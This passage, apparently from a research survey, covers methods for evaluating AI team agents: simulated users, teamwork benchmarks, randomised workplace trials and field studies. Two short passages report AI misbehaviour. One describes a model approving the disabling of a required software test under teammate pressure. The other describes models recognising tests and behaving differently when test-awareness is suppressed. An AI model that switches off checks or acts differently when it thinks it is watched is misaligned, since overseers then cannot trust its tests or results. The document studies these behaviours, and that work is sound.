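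The 18 tasks came from six levels of difficulty, which the researchers set by how often the agent passed each task in five runs with a simulated customer, from zero passes for the hardest tasks to five for the easiest. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to the simulated average of 50%, but the simulator's errors were much larger at some difficulty levels and went in both directions. On the hardest tasks, success rose from 0% with the simulator to 30.8% with people, while on tasks with 60% simulated success, it fell to 39.0%.

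Part of the improvement on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers chose them. A task that the agent truly passes 30% of the time has a 0.7⁵, or 17%, chance of failing five times in a row and being placed in the lowest level. Repeating such tasks with the same simulator would also produce some successes. This selection effect cannot easily explain the fall from 60% to 39.0%, because those tasks did not start with extreme success rates. But each level contained only three tasks, so one unusual task could greatly affect a level's result.

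The simulator also represented some groups less accurately than others. Among Americans, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Across difficulty levels, the agent's success rates with simulated and human users differed by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The study compared only these two combinations of race and dialect, so it cannot separate the effects of race from those of dialect. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the gap was 18.9 points for Indians, 17.6 for Nigerians and 15.6 for Kenyans, compared with 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English.

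No single correction would fix this. When the researchers told the simulator to be less polite, it represented the Indian and Kenyan participants better but the Nigerian participants worse. The change also altered the difficulty level of 11 of the 18 tasks.

### Where the two studies agree and differ

Both studies found that simulated customers are too polite and that success rates depend on who or what plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues emphasise that simulators make agents look better than they are. Seshadri and colleagues found this on moderately difficult tasks, but on the hardest tasks they found that simulators make agents look worse than they are.

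These findings are compatible because the overall error depends on the mix of tasks. A benchmark could, for example, contain only the two kinds of task with the largest errors.

| Mix of tasks | Success with the simulator | Success with American participants |
|---|---|---|
| 80% moderate, 20% hardest | 48% | 37% |
| 20% moderate, 80% hardest | 12% | 32% |

The simulator overstates the agent's success by 11 points in the first benchmark and understates it by 20 in the second. As with wizard studies, subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct the error. The two studies also used different agents and selections of tasks, which may account for some of the difference.

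Simulated and human conversations also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failures of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers, but only 24.5% of the failures with people. In most of the remaining failures with people, the person had misunderstood the task or left something out. Developers who read only simulated failures may therefore work on the agent's tool use when improving how it handles unclear requests matters most.

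The people in both studies were also playing roles, and none of them owned the air purifier or needed the refund. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons relied on similar role-players, and instead measures simulators against real purchases. Someone with a real problem may be less patient than a paid participant, which would make the gap between simulated and real users wider than these two studies suggest.

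### Faults that a realism score can miss

A developer could choose the simulator with the best realism score, but this works only if the score can detect a bad simulator. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying real sessions in which people had worked with agents on apps, games and other products, and deliberately introducing ten faults into the simulators. For example, they made the simulated user pursue a different goal, give up early, approve broken work or favour one agent.

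Of four earlier scoring methods, two detected six of the ten faults, one detected five, and the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none. That index compares the average behaviour of many users, so it can easily miss a simulated user who asks for the wrong thing in a normal tone. Its designers also built it for customer service, not for making apps. A new method from Zhou, Hsu and colleagues detected all ten faults, but they also chose the faults.

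Some scores improved when the simulator was damaged. One earlier method scored simulated users higher when they approved broken work. Giving up early could also look realistic, because the undamaged simulator wrote more messages than real users did, and cutting its sessions short brought the message count closer to theirs.

### From one simulated user to a simulated team

Simulating the eight engineers is harder than simulating eight customers because the engineers also react to one another. Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents*, describe VirT-Lab, a system in which language models play all the members of a team on a two-dimensional map. They tested it by simulating a rescue mission that three-person teams had carried out in *Minecraft*, in which a medic, an engineer and a transporter searched for 35 victims.

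After 20 simulated missions, the model-played members filled in a survey similar to the one the people had answered. They rated their teams lower than the people had on all six measures, with the largest gaps in coordination and leadership and the smallest in trust. This is weak evidence either way because the researchers had changed the survey, rescaled the human answers, and set the model-played members' trust in advance, high in ten missions and low in the other ten.

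When Almutairi and colleagues stopped the simulated team members from sending messages, the teams still rescued everyone, in about 718 time steps instead of 731. When they removed the members' memory, the mission took 1,062 steps. The simulation could therefore help a designer study how memory prevents repeated searches. It would be a poor place to test an agent that intervenes in conversations, because the conversations made little difference to the result. The members also had no memory of earlier missions together, so they were strangers, like the members of a temporary laboratory team.

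In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) took a narrower approach, testing one team member at a time. Their Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark puts a model in a team of two to five, where one scripted teammate causes a problem, such as pressing for an unsafe shortcut or withholding a key fact. Other language models play the remaining members. The model also attempts a version of each task alone with all the facts, and its score includes only the tasks it can solve that way, so a failure in the team is unlikely to be due to a lack of technical ability.

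Across 240 tasks, five leading models passed at least 93% of the tests of whether they would resist unsafe pressure, but only 45% of those that required winning back an upset colleague. They also missed chances to act without being asked. In one task, a supplier announced that prices would rise 9% on Monday, the day a colleague on leave had an order due. GPT-6 Astra found the order and placed it early, saving the team £1,677. Claude Opus 5.5 read the announcement four times but protected only its own orders from the increase.

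The benchmark can also isolate a cause that would be very hard to identify in a real workplace. Claude Opus 5.5 agreed to approve switching off a required software test in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43–48% when four or more backed the request. With fifteen neutral teammates it agreed in only 8%, so the increase came from pressure rather than team size.

There is little evidence that a model's score predicts how well it would work in a human team. Wu and colleagues took their eight dimensions of teamwork from research on people, which makes the choice of tasks reasonable. Two people checked 40 of the labels that language-model judges had given to messages, and agreed with 82.5% of them. That supports the labelling, but it does not show that a model with a higher score makes a better colleague for eight engineers, and Wu and colleagues leave live teams of people and AI to future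 work. Every test of initiative contains a genuine need, so the tests can detect a model that fails to act, but not one that also makes unwanted offers. To find out whether the scores apply to human teams, researchers would have to put models with different scores into such teams and see whether the ranking holds.

### Tidy tools and recognisable tests

The tools in a test can be as artificial as the simulated users. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) describes a benchmark that reproduces the disorder of real software, including vague instructions, advertisements among search results and cryptic error codes. In one example, a user asked for a 20-minute meal and the agent, confused by a sponsored result, recommended a 46-minute recipe. Such irrelevant information reduced the performance of strong models by 27.3% on average. When several kinds of disorder accumulated, performance fell by up to 63.2%.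 Google's Team Agent had a similar problem in shared folders full of abandoned plans. Clean data gives an agent no practice in deciding which files to ignore.

An agent may also recognize a test because the simulated customer is too polite or the simulated company too tidy to be real. In its 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic described tests in which the model remarked that someone was probably testing it. In some tests, the model behaved somewhat worse when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested. An agent that guards colleagues' secrets mainly when it suspects a test would score well on privacy and then leak those secrets at work. An agent that believes no real person is affected might also take risks during a test that it would otherwise avoid. Testers can remove some of the clues by using a real team's old messages and files, with the team's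 permission.

### Screening agents before people meet them

Despite these faults, simulation is often the sensible first step. It is cheap, with one model's run through the entire Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark costing between $1.80 and $662, excluding the simulated partners and judges. Every version of an agent can face the same awkward colleague. Simulation is also safe. In one of the benchmark's tasks, a teammate presses the model to allow a forbidden procedure on a patient who is running out of oxygen, which nobody could ethically arrange in a hospital. Rare failures are also easier to find, since 1,500 simulated trials may take less time than one trial with a standing team.

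A simulator can be useful for screening if it ranks agents in the right order, even if it does not predict their exact success rates. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues found that the simulator that behaved most like real users was not the one whose results best matched the ranking by real users. But simulated users, like wizards, can reverse the order. If simulated users volunteer all their information at once, an agent that asks good questions loses much of its advantage and may rank below one that does worse with real people.

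An agent that fails with an easy simulated user may still succeed with a person. On the hardest tasks in *Lost in Simulation*, the agent failed every simulated attempt but succeeded with nearly a third of the American participants. A failure is more conclusive when it does not depend on the user's behavior, such as when an agent books a meeting in a calendar it has no permission to change.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. For the meeting offer, a developer could run fifty versions in simulated chats and discard those that book the wrong people or reveal private appointments. At this stage, the developer should give little weight to the simulated engineers' opinions of the wording, because simulated users tend to respond politely to almost anything.

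## Randomised experiments with working teams

Simulated chats can rule out the worst versions of an agent, but the engineers' employer still has to find out whether the remaining ones help its own teams. Companies often test personal software by randomising individual users, but this method fails for an agent that a whole team shares. If the employer had forty teams of eight engineers, the method would involve tossing a coin for each of the 320 engineers and switching the agent on for those who get heads.

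### Interference between teammates

In a typical team, random assignment gives the agent to four of the eight engineers. When one of these four asks it a question, the other four can read its answer in the thread. If it proposes a meeting between an engineer who has the agent and one who does not, both have to respond. Statisticians call it interference when one person's outcome depends on the treatment someone else received.

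Suppose four engineers in a team of eight use an agent that saves them 20 minutes a week each, and the other four save 15 minutes each by reading its answers. Comparing the two halves of the team gives a benefit of five minutes, a quarter of what the agent actually saves its users. If its interruptions also take 30 minutes a week from each of the eight engineers, its users are 10 minutes worse off than without it and their teammates are 15 minutes worse off, but the comparison still shows a benefit of five minutes.

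Randomising individuals is reasonable when each person has a separate assistant. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a four-week experiment at the online retailer Alibaba with 5,940 new customer-service staff. The treated group saw an AI's suggested replies in an extra box on their own screens, and the others worked without them. Colleagues may have exchanged tips, but nobody had to read the suggestions shown to someone else.

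*Network Interference in Micro-Randomized Trials* (Li and Wager, 2022) distinguishes the direct effect of treating one person from the total effect of a treatment on people who influence one another. An employer deciding whether to install a team agent needs to know the total effect, which comparing teammates cannot measure.

### The cost of assigning whole teams

The usual solution is to randomise whole teams instead of individuals. If twenty teams get the agent and twenty do not, interference within a team becomes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. Some interference between teams may remain, for instance if an engineer copies the agent's answer into a company-wide channel.

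The cost of this solution is a loss of precision. People in the same team have the same lead and the same deadlines, so their outcomes tend to rise and fall together. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this as the share of all the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between teams. If individual outcomes have variance σ², the average of m unrelated people has variance σ²/m. For m teammates, the variance is:

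(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The expression in square brackets is the design effect, the same correction that applies to repeated responses from one agent. Each person has m − 1 teammates, and the data from each teammate partly repeat what the researcher already has. With teams of eight and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4, so the 160 people in twenty teams provide about as much information as 67 unrelated people.

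| ρ | Design effect for teams of eight | Unrelated people to whom 160 team members are equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 160 |
| 0.05 | 1.35 | 119 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 67 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 36 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 20 |

Adding teams helps much more than enlarging them. With ρ = 0.2, doubling every team to sixteen members would raise the effective sample size from 67 to only 80, while adding ten teams of eight would raise it to 100.

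If the outcome has only one value per team, such as the minutes to a decision, each team is a single observation. *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a laboratory study of AI and creative decisions, recruited 450 students but had only 30 teams in each condition. This gave it an 80% chance of detecting a large difference between two conditions, about 0.74 standard deviations. By the usual approximation, the number of teams needed per condition is about 16 divided by the square of the difference. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 400 teams per condition, and few companies have 800 teams doing comparable work.

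Researchers can get more from forty teams by measuring each one repeatedly and varying when it has the agent.

### Staggered introduction

In a staggered introduction, which medical researchers call a stepped-wedge trial, every team starts without the agent and receives it at a randomly chosen time. The employer could randomly divide its forty teams into four groups of ten and give the agent to one more group at the start of each month from month two to month five. In month three, twenty teams would have the agent and twenty would still be waiting. The employer would have to train only ten teams at a time, and no team would have to give the agent up.

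2 Minute Medicine's *ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers* describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 66 clinicians to receive an AI note-taker in one of three waves, six weeks apart. The researchers could stagger the rollout by individual instead of by team because each clinician's notes come from their own appointments.

The design estimates how adding the agent affects a team, including people who never address it. It can also show how the effect changes during the first few months. But by month five every team has the agent, so no teams without it remain for comparison. If memory causes trouble only after half a year, this trial will not detect it.

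The analysis has to account for both exposure time, measured from the day a team receives the agent, and calendar time, measured from the start of the trial. Novelty and learning effects depend on exposure time, while the effect of a company-wide deadline depends on calendar time. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2025), in *Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary*, explain that researchers have traditionally assumed that the treatment effect appears at once and stays constant, and that this assumption can produce an estimate with the wrong sign.

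In an invented example, two groups are identical apart from the agent, which improves a score by 1 point in a team's first month of use and by 4 points in its second.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early group | 0 | +1 (first month of use) | +4 (second month of use) |
| Late group | 0 | 0 | +1 (first month of use) |
| Gap between the groups | 0 | 1 | 3 |

An analysis that assumes a constant effect also assumes that the agent creates a gap only in month two, when just one group has it. It therefore treats the average gap in months one and three, 1.5, as an ordinary difference between the groups. Subtracting this from the month-two gap of 1 gives an estimated effect of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which suggests that the agent did harm, although it helped in every month of use, by 2.5 points on average.

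Estimating a separate effect for each month of use avoids the error. The effect in the first month of use is +1 point, estimated from month two. In month three, the early group is 3 points ahead of a comparison group that is itself up 1 point, so the effect in the second month of use is +4 points.

An effect can vary with calendar time or with the time since a team started using the agent. Lee and colleagues show that choosing the wrong one for the analysis can also reverse the sign of the estimated effect. They assume for simplicity that an effect varies with only one of them. The effect of an LLM agent is likely to vary with both, because teams learn to use it while its supplier updates the model. Employers should keep the same model version until the trial ends if they can.

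### Switching the agent on and off

In a switchback experiment, the researcher repeatedly turns the agent on and off for each team, choosing at random each Monday whether the team has it that week. The researcher then compares each team's weeks with the agent to its weeks without it. A team that is always slow is slow in both kinds of week, so permanent differences between teams cancel out.

The main weakness of this design is carry-over, an effect that lasts into the next period. Suppose the agent adds 4 points in a week when it is on, and 2 of them persist through the following week if it is then off. If a coin toss decides each week whether the agent is on, half of the off weeks follow an on week, so off weeks average +1 and the estimated effect is 3 instead of 4. If on and off weeks strictly alternate, every off week after the first gains 2 points from the week before, and the estimate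 drops to about 2.

Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, calculated how carry-over affects the error of the estimate, assuming that its influence shrinks by a roughly constant proportion in each period. If there is no carry-over, the error falls as T^(−1/2), where T is the length of the experiment, so halving the error takes four times as long. Carry-over slows this to T^(−1/3) for a standard design, so halving the error takes eight times as long. Ignoring the data from the start of each period, known as a burn-in, brings the rate back to nearly T^(−1/2). In the example, a researcher could ignore Monday to Wednesday after every switch.

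A team agent's memory may not fade in this way. The bugs it filed last week are still in the bug list, its summary is still the record of the meeting, and the engineers remember what it told them. The researcher can delete the agent's private notes at every switch, but the trial would then test an agent that never remembers more than a week. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) warns that switchbacks may be unsuitable where carry-over is significant, switching is costly or the system changes rapidly. All three can be true of a persistent agent. The design is better suited to features with little lasting effect, such as emoji reactions.

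A switchback can also look more precise than it is. According to *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026), these experiments can produce many observations but relatively few independent assignments. If one team has the agent in three weeks out of six, it may write 5,000 messages, but there are only 20 possible schedules. Even if the three weeks with the agent are the team's three best, there was a 1 in 20 chance of that result if the agent had no effect. Running the experiment in forty teams, each with its own schedule, largely solves this problem.

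### Randomising each message

If the employer has already decided to keep the agent and wants to know only whether the meeting offer is worthwhile, it can use a micro-randomised trial, a method from health research. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) describes HeartSteps, an app meant to get inactive people moving. At set times the app randomly sent a suggestion to walk for a few minutes, a suggestion for a shorter movement, or nothing. Each person was randomised many times, so the researchers could compare the moments with and without a suggestion.

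For the meeting offer, the trial would work as follows:

1. The agent follows the thread as usual and decides that it would now offer a meeting. Separate software holds the message back.
2. The software checks whether an offer makes sense. If one of the two engineers is on leave, it posts nothing and excludes the moment from the comparison, just as an exercise app should never send suggestions to someone who is driving.
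3. Otherwise, a random draw decides whether the offer appears. The software records the moment either way.
4. The researcher measures a short-term outcome chosen in advance, such as whether the two engineers have settled the matter by the end of the day.

Offers have to be randomised by post rather than by reader, because everyone in the thread sees the same message. If each of forty teams had two moments a month when an offer could be made, six months would produce 480 moments, about half of them with an offer. The researcher can then check whether offers help more after sixty messages than after forty, or more on Mondays than just before a release.

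The trial measures the effect of one more offer on a team that is used to receiving about half of them. Qian and colleagues warn that repeated notifications can become a burden and that people gradually stop noticing them, so each offer might help less if the agent made every one. Researchers can test for this by giving some teams a 20% chance of each offer and others an 80% chance. The trial also cannot measure harm that builds up slowly, such as a junior engineer's growing reluctance to disagree in public, because that reluctance is also present when the agent makes no offer.

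| Design | What the researcher randomises | What it estimates | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered introduction | When each team receives the agent | The effect of having the agent, and how it changes over the first months | Effects that appear after every team has it |
| Switchback | Which weeks each team has the agent | The effect of having the agent this week | Lasting effects, and the value of a long memory |
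| Micro-randomised trial | Whether each message appears | The short-term effect of speaking at that moment | Whether the team should have the agent at all |

The employer could combine the designs by introducing the agent to teams at different times and then randomising its meeting offers. The best-known experiments with AI at work are simpler, and each lacks something that the eight engineers have.

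### Real staff and a one-day task

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in a journal in 2026, reports an experiment that randomly assigned 791 Procter & Gamble professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. An earlier version of the paper reports 776, the number who completed all the surveys. Each pair combined someone from research and development with someone from the commercial side. In one-day online workshops between May and July 2024, participants developed ideas for their own business units and had a chance to present the best ones to company leaders. Expert judges scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

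| Condition | Proposals | Quality compared with people working alone without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, with AI | 155 | +0.37 standard deviations |
| Pair, without AI | 115 | +0.24 |
| Pair, with AI | 126 | +0.39 |

The experiment is widely quoted for finding that one person with AI did about as well as a pair without it, but comparing pairs with and without AI is more relevant to a team deciding whether to adopt it. Pairs with AI scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher than pairs without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). These figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.10 to +0.39, which is consistent with AI doing nothing for pairs or helping them as much as it helped individuals. The experiment had 241 pairs, six times as many teams as the experiment at the engineers' employer.

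AI also made pairs worse at choosing their best idea. Each pair or individual wrote five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for individuals and pairs with AI. The AI users started with better ideas, which more than made up for their poorer choices.

Most partners were strangers, and a bad working relationship had no consequences for them after the experiment. The AI was a GPT-4-based chat tool that responded only when prompted, so the experiment includes no unprompted messages or misfires.

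### Recruits whose advertisements went live

Ju and Aral's experiment in *Collaborating with AI Agents* tested an agent that acted on its own, but it did not use existing teams. The researchers recruited 2,234 Americans online in October 2024 and paired each with another recruit or with an agent based on GPT-4o. The pairs had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Every ten seconds, software prompted the agent to decide whether to act, for example by editing the text, choosing a picture or sending a message.

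People paired with the agent produced 50% more advertisements per worker. Independent raters scored their text higher and their images lower than those of the human pairs. The advertisements also resembled one another more. Nobody worked alone, so the experiment compares an AI partner with a human partner and cannot show what the agent added to one person's work. The researchers excluded 83 human pairs, 14% of the total, because one partner dropped out or ran out of time. An AI partner never drops out, so excluding these pairs probably makes human partners look more dependable than they were.

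Ju and Aral then ran 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where the advertisements received 4.9 million impressions and 7,546 clicks over 20 days. On average, the two kinds of team did equally well. The estimates imply that the click rate of human-AI advertisements was between 6% lower and 4% higher than that of the others. One reason for the similar performance is that an extra point of text quality on the raters' seven-point scale was associated with only about 3.5% more clicks, and text from human-AI teams scored only a third of a point higher.

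The follow-up is a useful check because it measured the behaviour of people who did not know they were evaluating the advertisements, rather than raters' opinions. It does not weaken the finding on output, since producing more advertisements of equal effect is still valuable. But the field test covered only the advertisements, so its five million impressions provide no evidence about how well a team and an agent would work together in their third month.

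### Comparing versions of an agent in use

*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) studied people doing their own everyday programming. Its method, PULSE, compares versions of an agent that people have already chosen to use. The study applied PULSE to OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, in more than 36,000 sessions with about 15,000 users. Each new conversation used a randomly assigned version, so the same person could get different versions on different days.

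After the agent finished a piece of work, the software asked the user to rate it from one to five stars. Only about 5% of sessions received a rating. To make use of the rest, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict a session's rating from 15 features, including the user's tone, signs that the agent had misunderstood an instruction, and whether the session ended with the code being sent to the shared project. They then estimated the average rating of each version as:

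average rating = A + λ × (U − R)

A is the average of the real ratings, U is the average predicted rating of the unrated sessions, and R is the average predicted rating of the rated ones. The weight λ is larger when the predictions are more accurate. Suppose the rated sessions average 4.1 stars, and the model predicts an average of 4.0 for them and 3.8 for the unrated ones. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 4.1 + 0.5 × (3.8 − 4.0) = 4.0 stars.

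If the model always predicts 0.3 stars too low, U and R are too low by the same amount and the error cancels. It does not cancel if people who leave ratings differ from those who don't in ways the model cannot detect. Chen and colleagues found that rated and unrated sessions were similar on most features, although users who gave ratings had written more messages. A user who gave up and closed the window might look much like one who was satisfied and had nothing more to ask.

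The researchers compared three design choices:

- Language model: users rated Claude Sonnet 4 about 6% higher than Claude Sonnet 3.7, and GPT-5 about 8% lower than Claude Sonnet 4.
- Planning: showing users the agent's task list raised satisfaction by about 3%.
- Memory: summarising old parts of the conversation sooner saved money without a detectable loss of satisfaction.

Chen and colleagues report that adding the predictions narrowed the confidence intervals by 39.5% on average. Achieving this without the predictions would take about 2.7 times as many ratings. The interval for the difference between the two Claude models shrank from between −4% and +12% to between +2% and +8%, which made the difference statistically significant.

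This gain is surprisingly large. In theory, the method can at best shrink an interval to √(1 − r²) of its original width, where r is the correlation between predicted and real ratings. The researchers report a correlation of 0.29 for their best model, which would narrow the intervals by only about 4%. Narrowing them by 40% would require a correlation of about 0.8. The predictions may have fitted the rated sessions in these tests unusually well, perhaps because the model was trained on the same sessions. In that case the published intervals would be too narrow. The method is sound in principle, but the predictions should come from a model that was not trained on the ratings it is predicting.

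GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven matching kinds of task. This is good evidence that a higher benchmark score does not guarantee happier users. Chen and colleagues also describe the benchmark differences and the user ratings as negatively correlated. They give the correlation as −0.18 in one place and −0.11 in another, but the seven pairs of figures they list give about +0.3. With only seven pairs, none of these values is distinguishable from zero.

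PULSE suits a team agent best when the version being tested makes no lasting changes that could affect later conversations. If each conversation in a team's chat were randomly assigned one of two models, both would read and write the same notes, so a mistake saved by one model could later lower the other's rating. A star rating also reflects only the opinion of the person who gave the command, and colleagues who had to read the exchange may feel differently.

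### When people will not work without AI

An experiment on whether people should have AI at all needs some of them to work without it. PULSE also avoids this difficulty, because every user has an agent throughout.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 programmers list 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%. The trial used early-2025 tools, so its results no longer describe current ones, but the gap between belief and measurement is a good reason not to rely on a team's own estimate of the time an agent saves.

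METR, which ran this trial, began a larger one in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). With AI, the original programmers now took an estimated 18% less time (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and the true speedup probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of those who did said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they might have to do them without AI.

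Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40. The average saving is 26%. If the programmer submits only the 60, the trial will find a saving of 10%. The random assignment is still fair, but it covers only the tasks that the programmer is willing to do without AI.

The same problem probably affected the first trial to some extent. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in that trial recalled not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. The later trial had further problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, one programmer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and people who ran several agents at once could not easily say how long each task had taken.

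METR proposed several changes, each with a drawback. Shorter, better-paid experiments should persuade more people to follow the rules, but would show less about long-term use. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop people from choosing which ones to submit, but the work would no longer be their own. Assigning each programmer to work entirely with or without AI would also prevent this, but METR expects that even more programmers would then refuse to take part and that the results would be less precise.

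The engineers' employer faces a similar choice. In a switchback, a team that likes its agent may save difficult work for the weeks when the agent is on, which would make those weeks look slow. A staggered introduction avoids this if the teams are new to the agent, because nobody has to give up something they rely on. But the waiting teams may already use personal assistants, and the trial then measures what a shared agent adds to those. A micro-randomised trial disrupts people's work least, since it withholds only some of the agent's messages and people never know when one is missing.

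### Teams that gain and teams that lose

All these designs normally produce an average, which can show a gain even when some teams are seriously harmed. If thirty teams each save 3 hours a week with the agent and the other ten each lose 1 hour, the average saving is 2 hours. The average is also 2 hours if the thirty teams each save 5 hours and the other ten each lose 7. An employer should probably install the agent everywhere in the first case, and try to find out what is different about the ten teams in the second.

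Researchers cannot simply count the teams with negative results, because each team's result includes chance. Suppose a switchback in forty teams finds an average gain of 2 hours a week. The results of the individual teams have a standard deviation of 5 hours, and the standard error of each team's result is 4 hours. Subtracting the variance due to chance gives the standard deviation of the true effects:

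√(5² − 4²) = 3 hours

If the true effects follow a bell curve with an average of 2 hours and a standard deviation of 3, the agent harms about a quarter of the teams. If every team truly gained 2 hours, chance alone would still make about 31% of them appear to lose, so a list of "losing teams" might contain none that the agent had harmed.

A staggered introduction provides less information about individual teams, because each team switches from working without the agent to working with it only once, and other things change at the same time. It can compare kinds of team, such as those with and without a manager in the chat. The researcher should choose these kinds before seeing the results, because forty teams can be divided in so many ways that some difference is likely to appear by chance. Results from small groups are also unreliable. In the OpenHands study, users rated GPT-5 24% higher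 than Claude Sonnet 4 for repairing automated test systems and 18% lower for writing programs from scratch, but some of these comparisons used as few as 35 ratings.

A research report can show the spread with a prediction interval, the range in which the effect on one new team is likely to fall. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 hours gained, and the 95% prediction interval for a new team runs from about 4 hours lost to 8 hours gained. The confidence interval helps an employer that will install the agent in hundreds of teams and cares about the total, but the lead of a single team will find the prediction interval more useful.

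*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review that includes 13 studies of AI note-takers for clinicians, found that the prediction intervals for the effect on burnout included zero, even though the best trials had reported less exhaustion. A hospital that buys such a tool could therefore see no benefit, or even a slight increase in burnout.

For a team agent, the report should also state whether it gives equal weight to each team or to each person. If the agent helps thirty teams of four and harms ten teams of twenty, three-quarters of the teams benefit, but 200 of the 320 people are harmed.

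## Logs, interviews and staged release

An experiment may show that an agent harms about a quarter of a company's teams, but not what goes wrong in them. Somebody has to observe the agent at work to find that out. Many employers also have to rely on methods without random assignment, because they have three teams instead of forty or have already given everyone the agent.

| Method | What it can observe | What it misses |
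|---|---|---|
| Technology probe | How people take up an unfamiliar function, and what they would like instead | Whether a finished agent would help |
| Interviews | Reasons, feelings and memorable incidents | How often things happen, and whatever people forget or hide |
| Diaries | Experiences, on the day they happen | Events the writer did not notice |
| Workplace observation | Talk and work outside the chat | Rare events, and teams the observer is not with |
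| Activity logs | Every recorded action and its time | Reasons, and anything that happens off the system |
| Replay | What a new version would do in an old situation | How people would respond |

### Technology probes

A technology probe is a simple working device that researchers put into people's everyday surroundings to learn about the people and find ideas for later designs. Hutchinson, Mackay and colleagues developed the method with families in France, Sweden and the United States (*Technology Probes*, 2003). One probe linked relatives' homes through a screen of digital sticky notes. In one American family, a couple with two children and both sets of grandparents wrote more than 120 notes in six weeks, but the two sets of grandparents never wrote to each other directly. In interviews, the family explained that the grandparents got along and seldom needed to talk. Without the interviews,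 the lack of notes between them could have looked like a fault in the software.

A probe has very few functions, and researchers leave it unchanged during the study. Qadri and colleagues used Google's Team Agent as a probe, but its many functions and repeated revisions make it harder to tell which feature caused a reaction.

A stricter probe of the meeting offer would be an agent that can do nothing else. Over six weeks, the eight engineers might accept its offers, ask for a private version, or start saying "shall I book a room?" as a joke when an argument has gone on too long. A designer could learn a lot from that joke, but such reactions do not measure demand, because a probe is new to its users and may deliberately lack obvious functions to provoke a reaction.

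### Interviews, diaries and observation

Interviews are the easiest way to learn why somebody muted an agent, but people may not admit what they do with AI. *Configuration Work* (2025), a study of language models at work, found that many workers conceal or play down their use, especially where company rules discourage it. To address this, the researchers met participants in a studio away from the workplace and asked them to bring their conversation logs, so the discussion could start from a record instead of a memory.

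Diaries shorten the time between an event and a participant's account of it. In *One Is Not Enough* (2026), participants filled in a short web form each time they used an AI model over four days, recording which model they chose, why, and how satisfied they were. Researchers then interviewed them about the entries. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), South Korean office workers who relied heavily on language models kept a diary while going without them for four days. They discovered how much their work depended on the models and what they valued about working independently. A team could similarly withdraw its agent and ask users to keep diaries, although the researchers warn that a month might give different results from four days.

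Having people write one entry per use works better for studying a personal assistant than a team agent. Most of an engineer's contact with a shared agent consists of reading messages meant for someone else, and people don't write entries about questions they scrolled past. The researcher can instead prompt people at random times and ask, for example, whether they have just seen a request they could have answered but didn't. With three prompts a day, eight engineers would produce 480 entries in 20 working days if they answered every prompt. They would probably skip prompts on their busiest days, when interruptions are most disruptive.

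An observer in the office can see things that nobody writes down. For example, an engineer might read the agent's message, sigh, and walk over to a colleague's desk to settle the question there. The chat log would show only that the engineer didn't reply. However, an observer can follow very few people at once and may read too much into small reactions like the sigh.

In the three-month MalleableSpace study, Chen and colleagues used a less demanding substitute, a weekly group discussion of one to two hours. Participants could compare experiences while their memories were fresh. They also heard one another's opinions every week, and each session began with the researchers presenting their latest improvements, which may have made blunt criticism awkward.

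### What activity logs show about oversight

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes an agent's log as a record of its intermediate decisions, its tool use and the state of its work, much of which does not appear in the final output. Developers of a proactive agent should also log when it considered speaking but stayed silent, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it held back or failed to notice anything.

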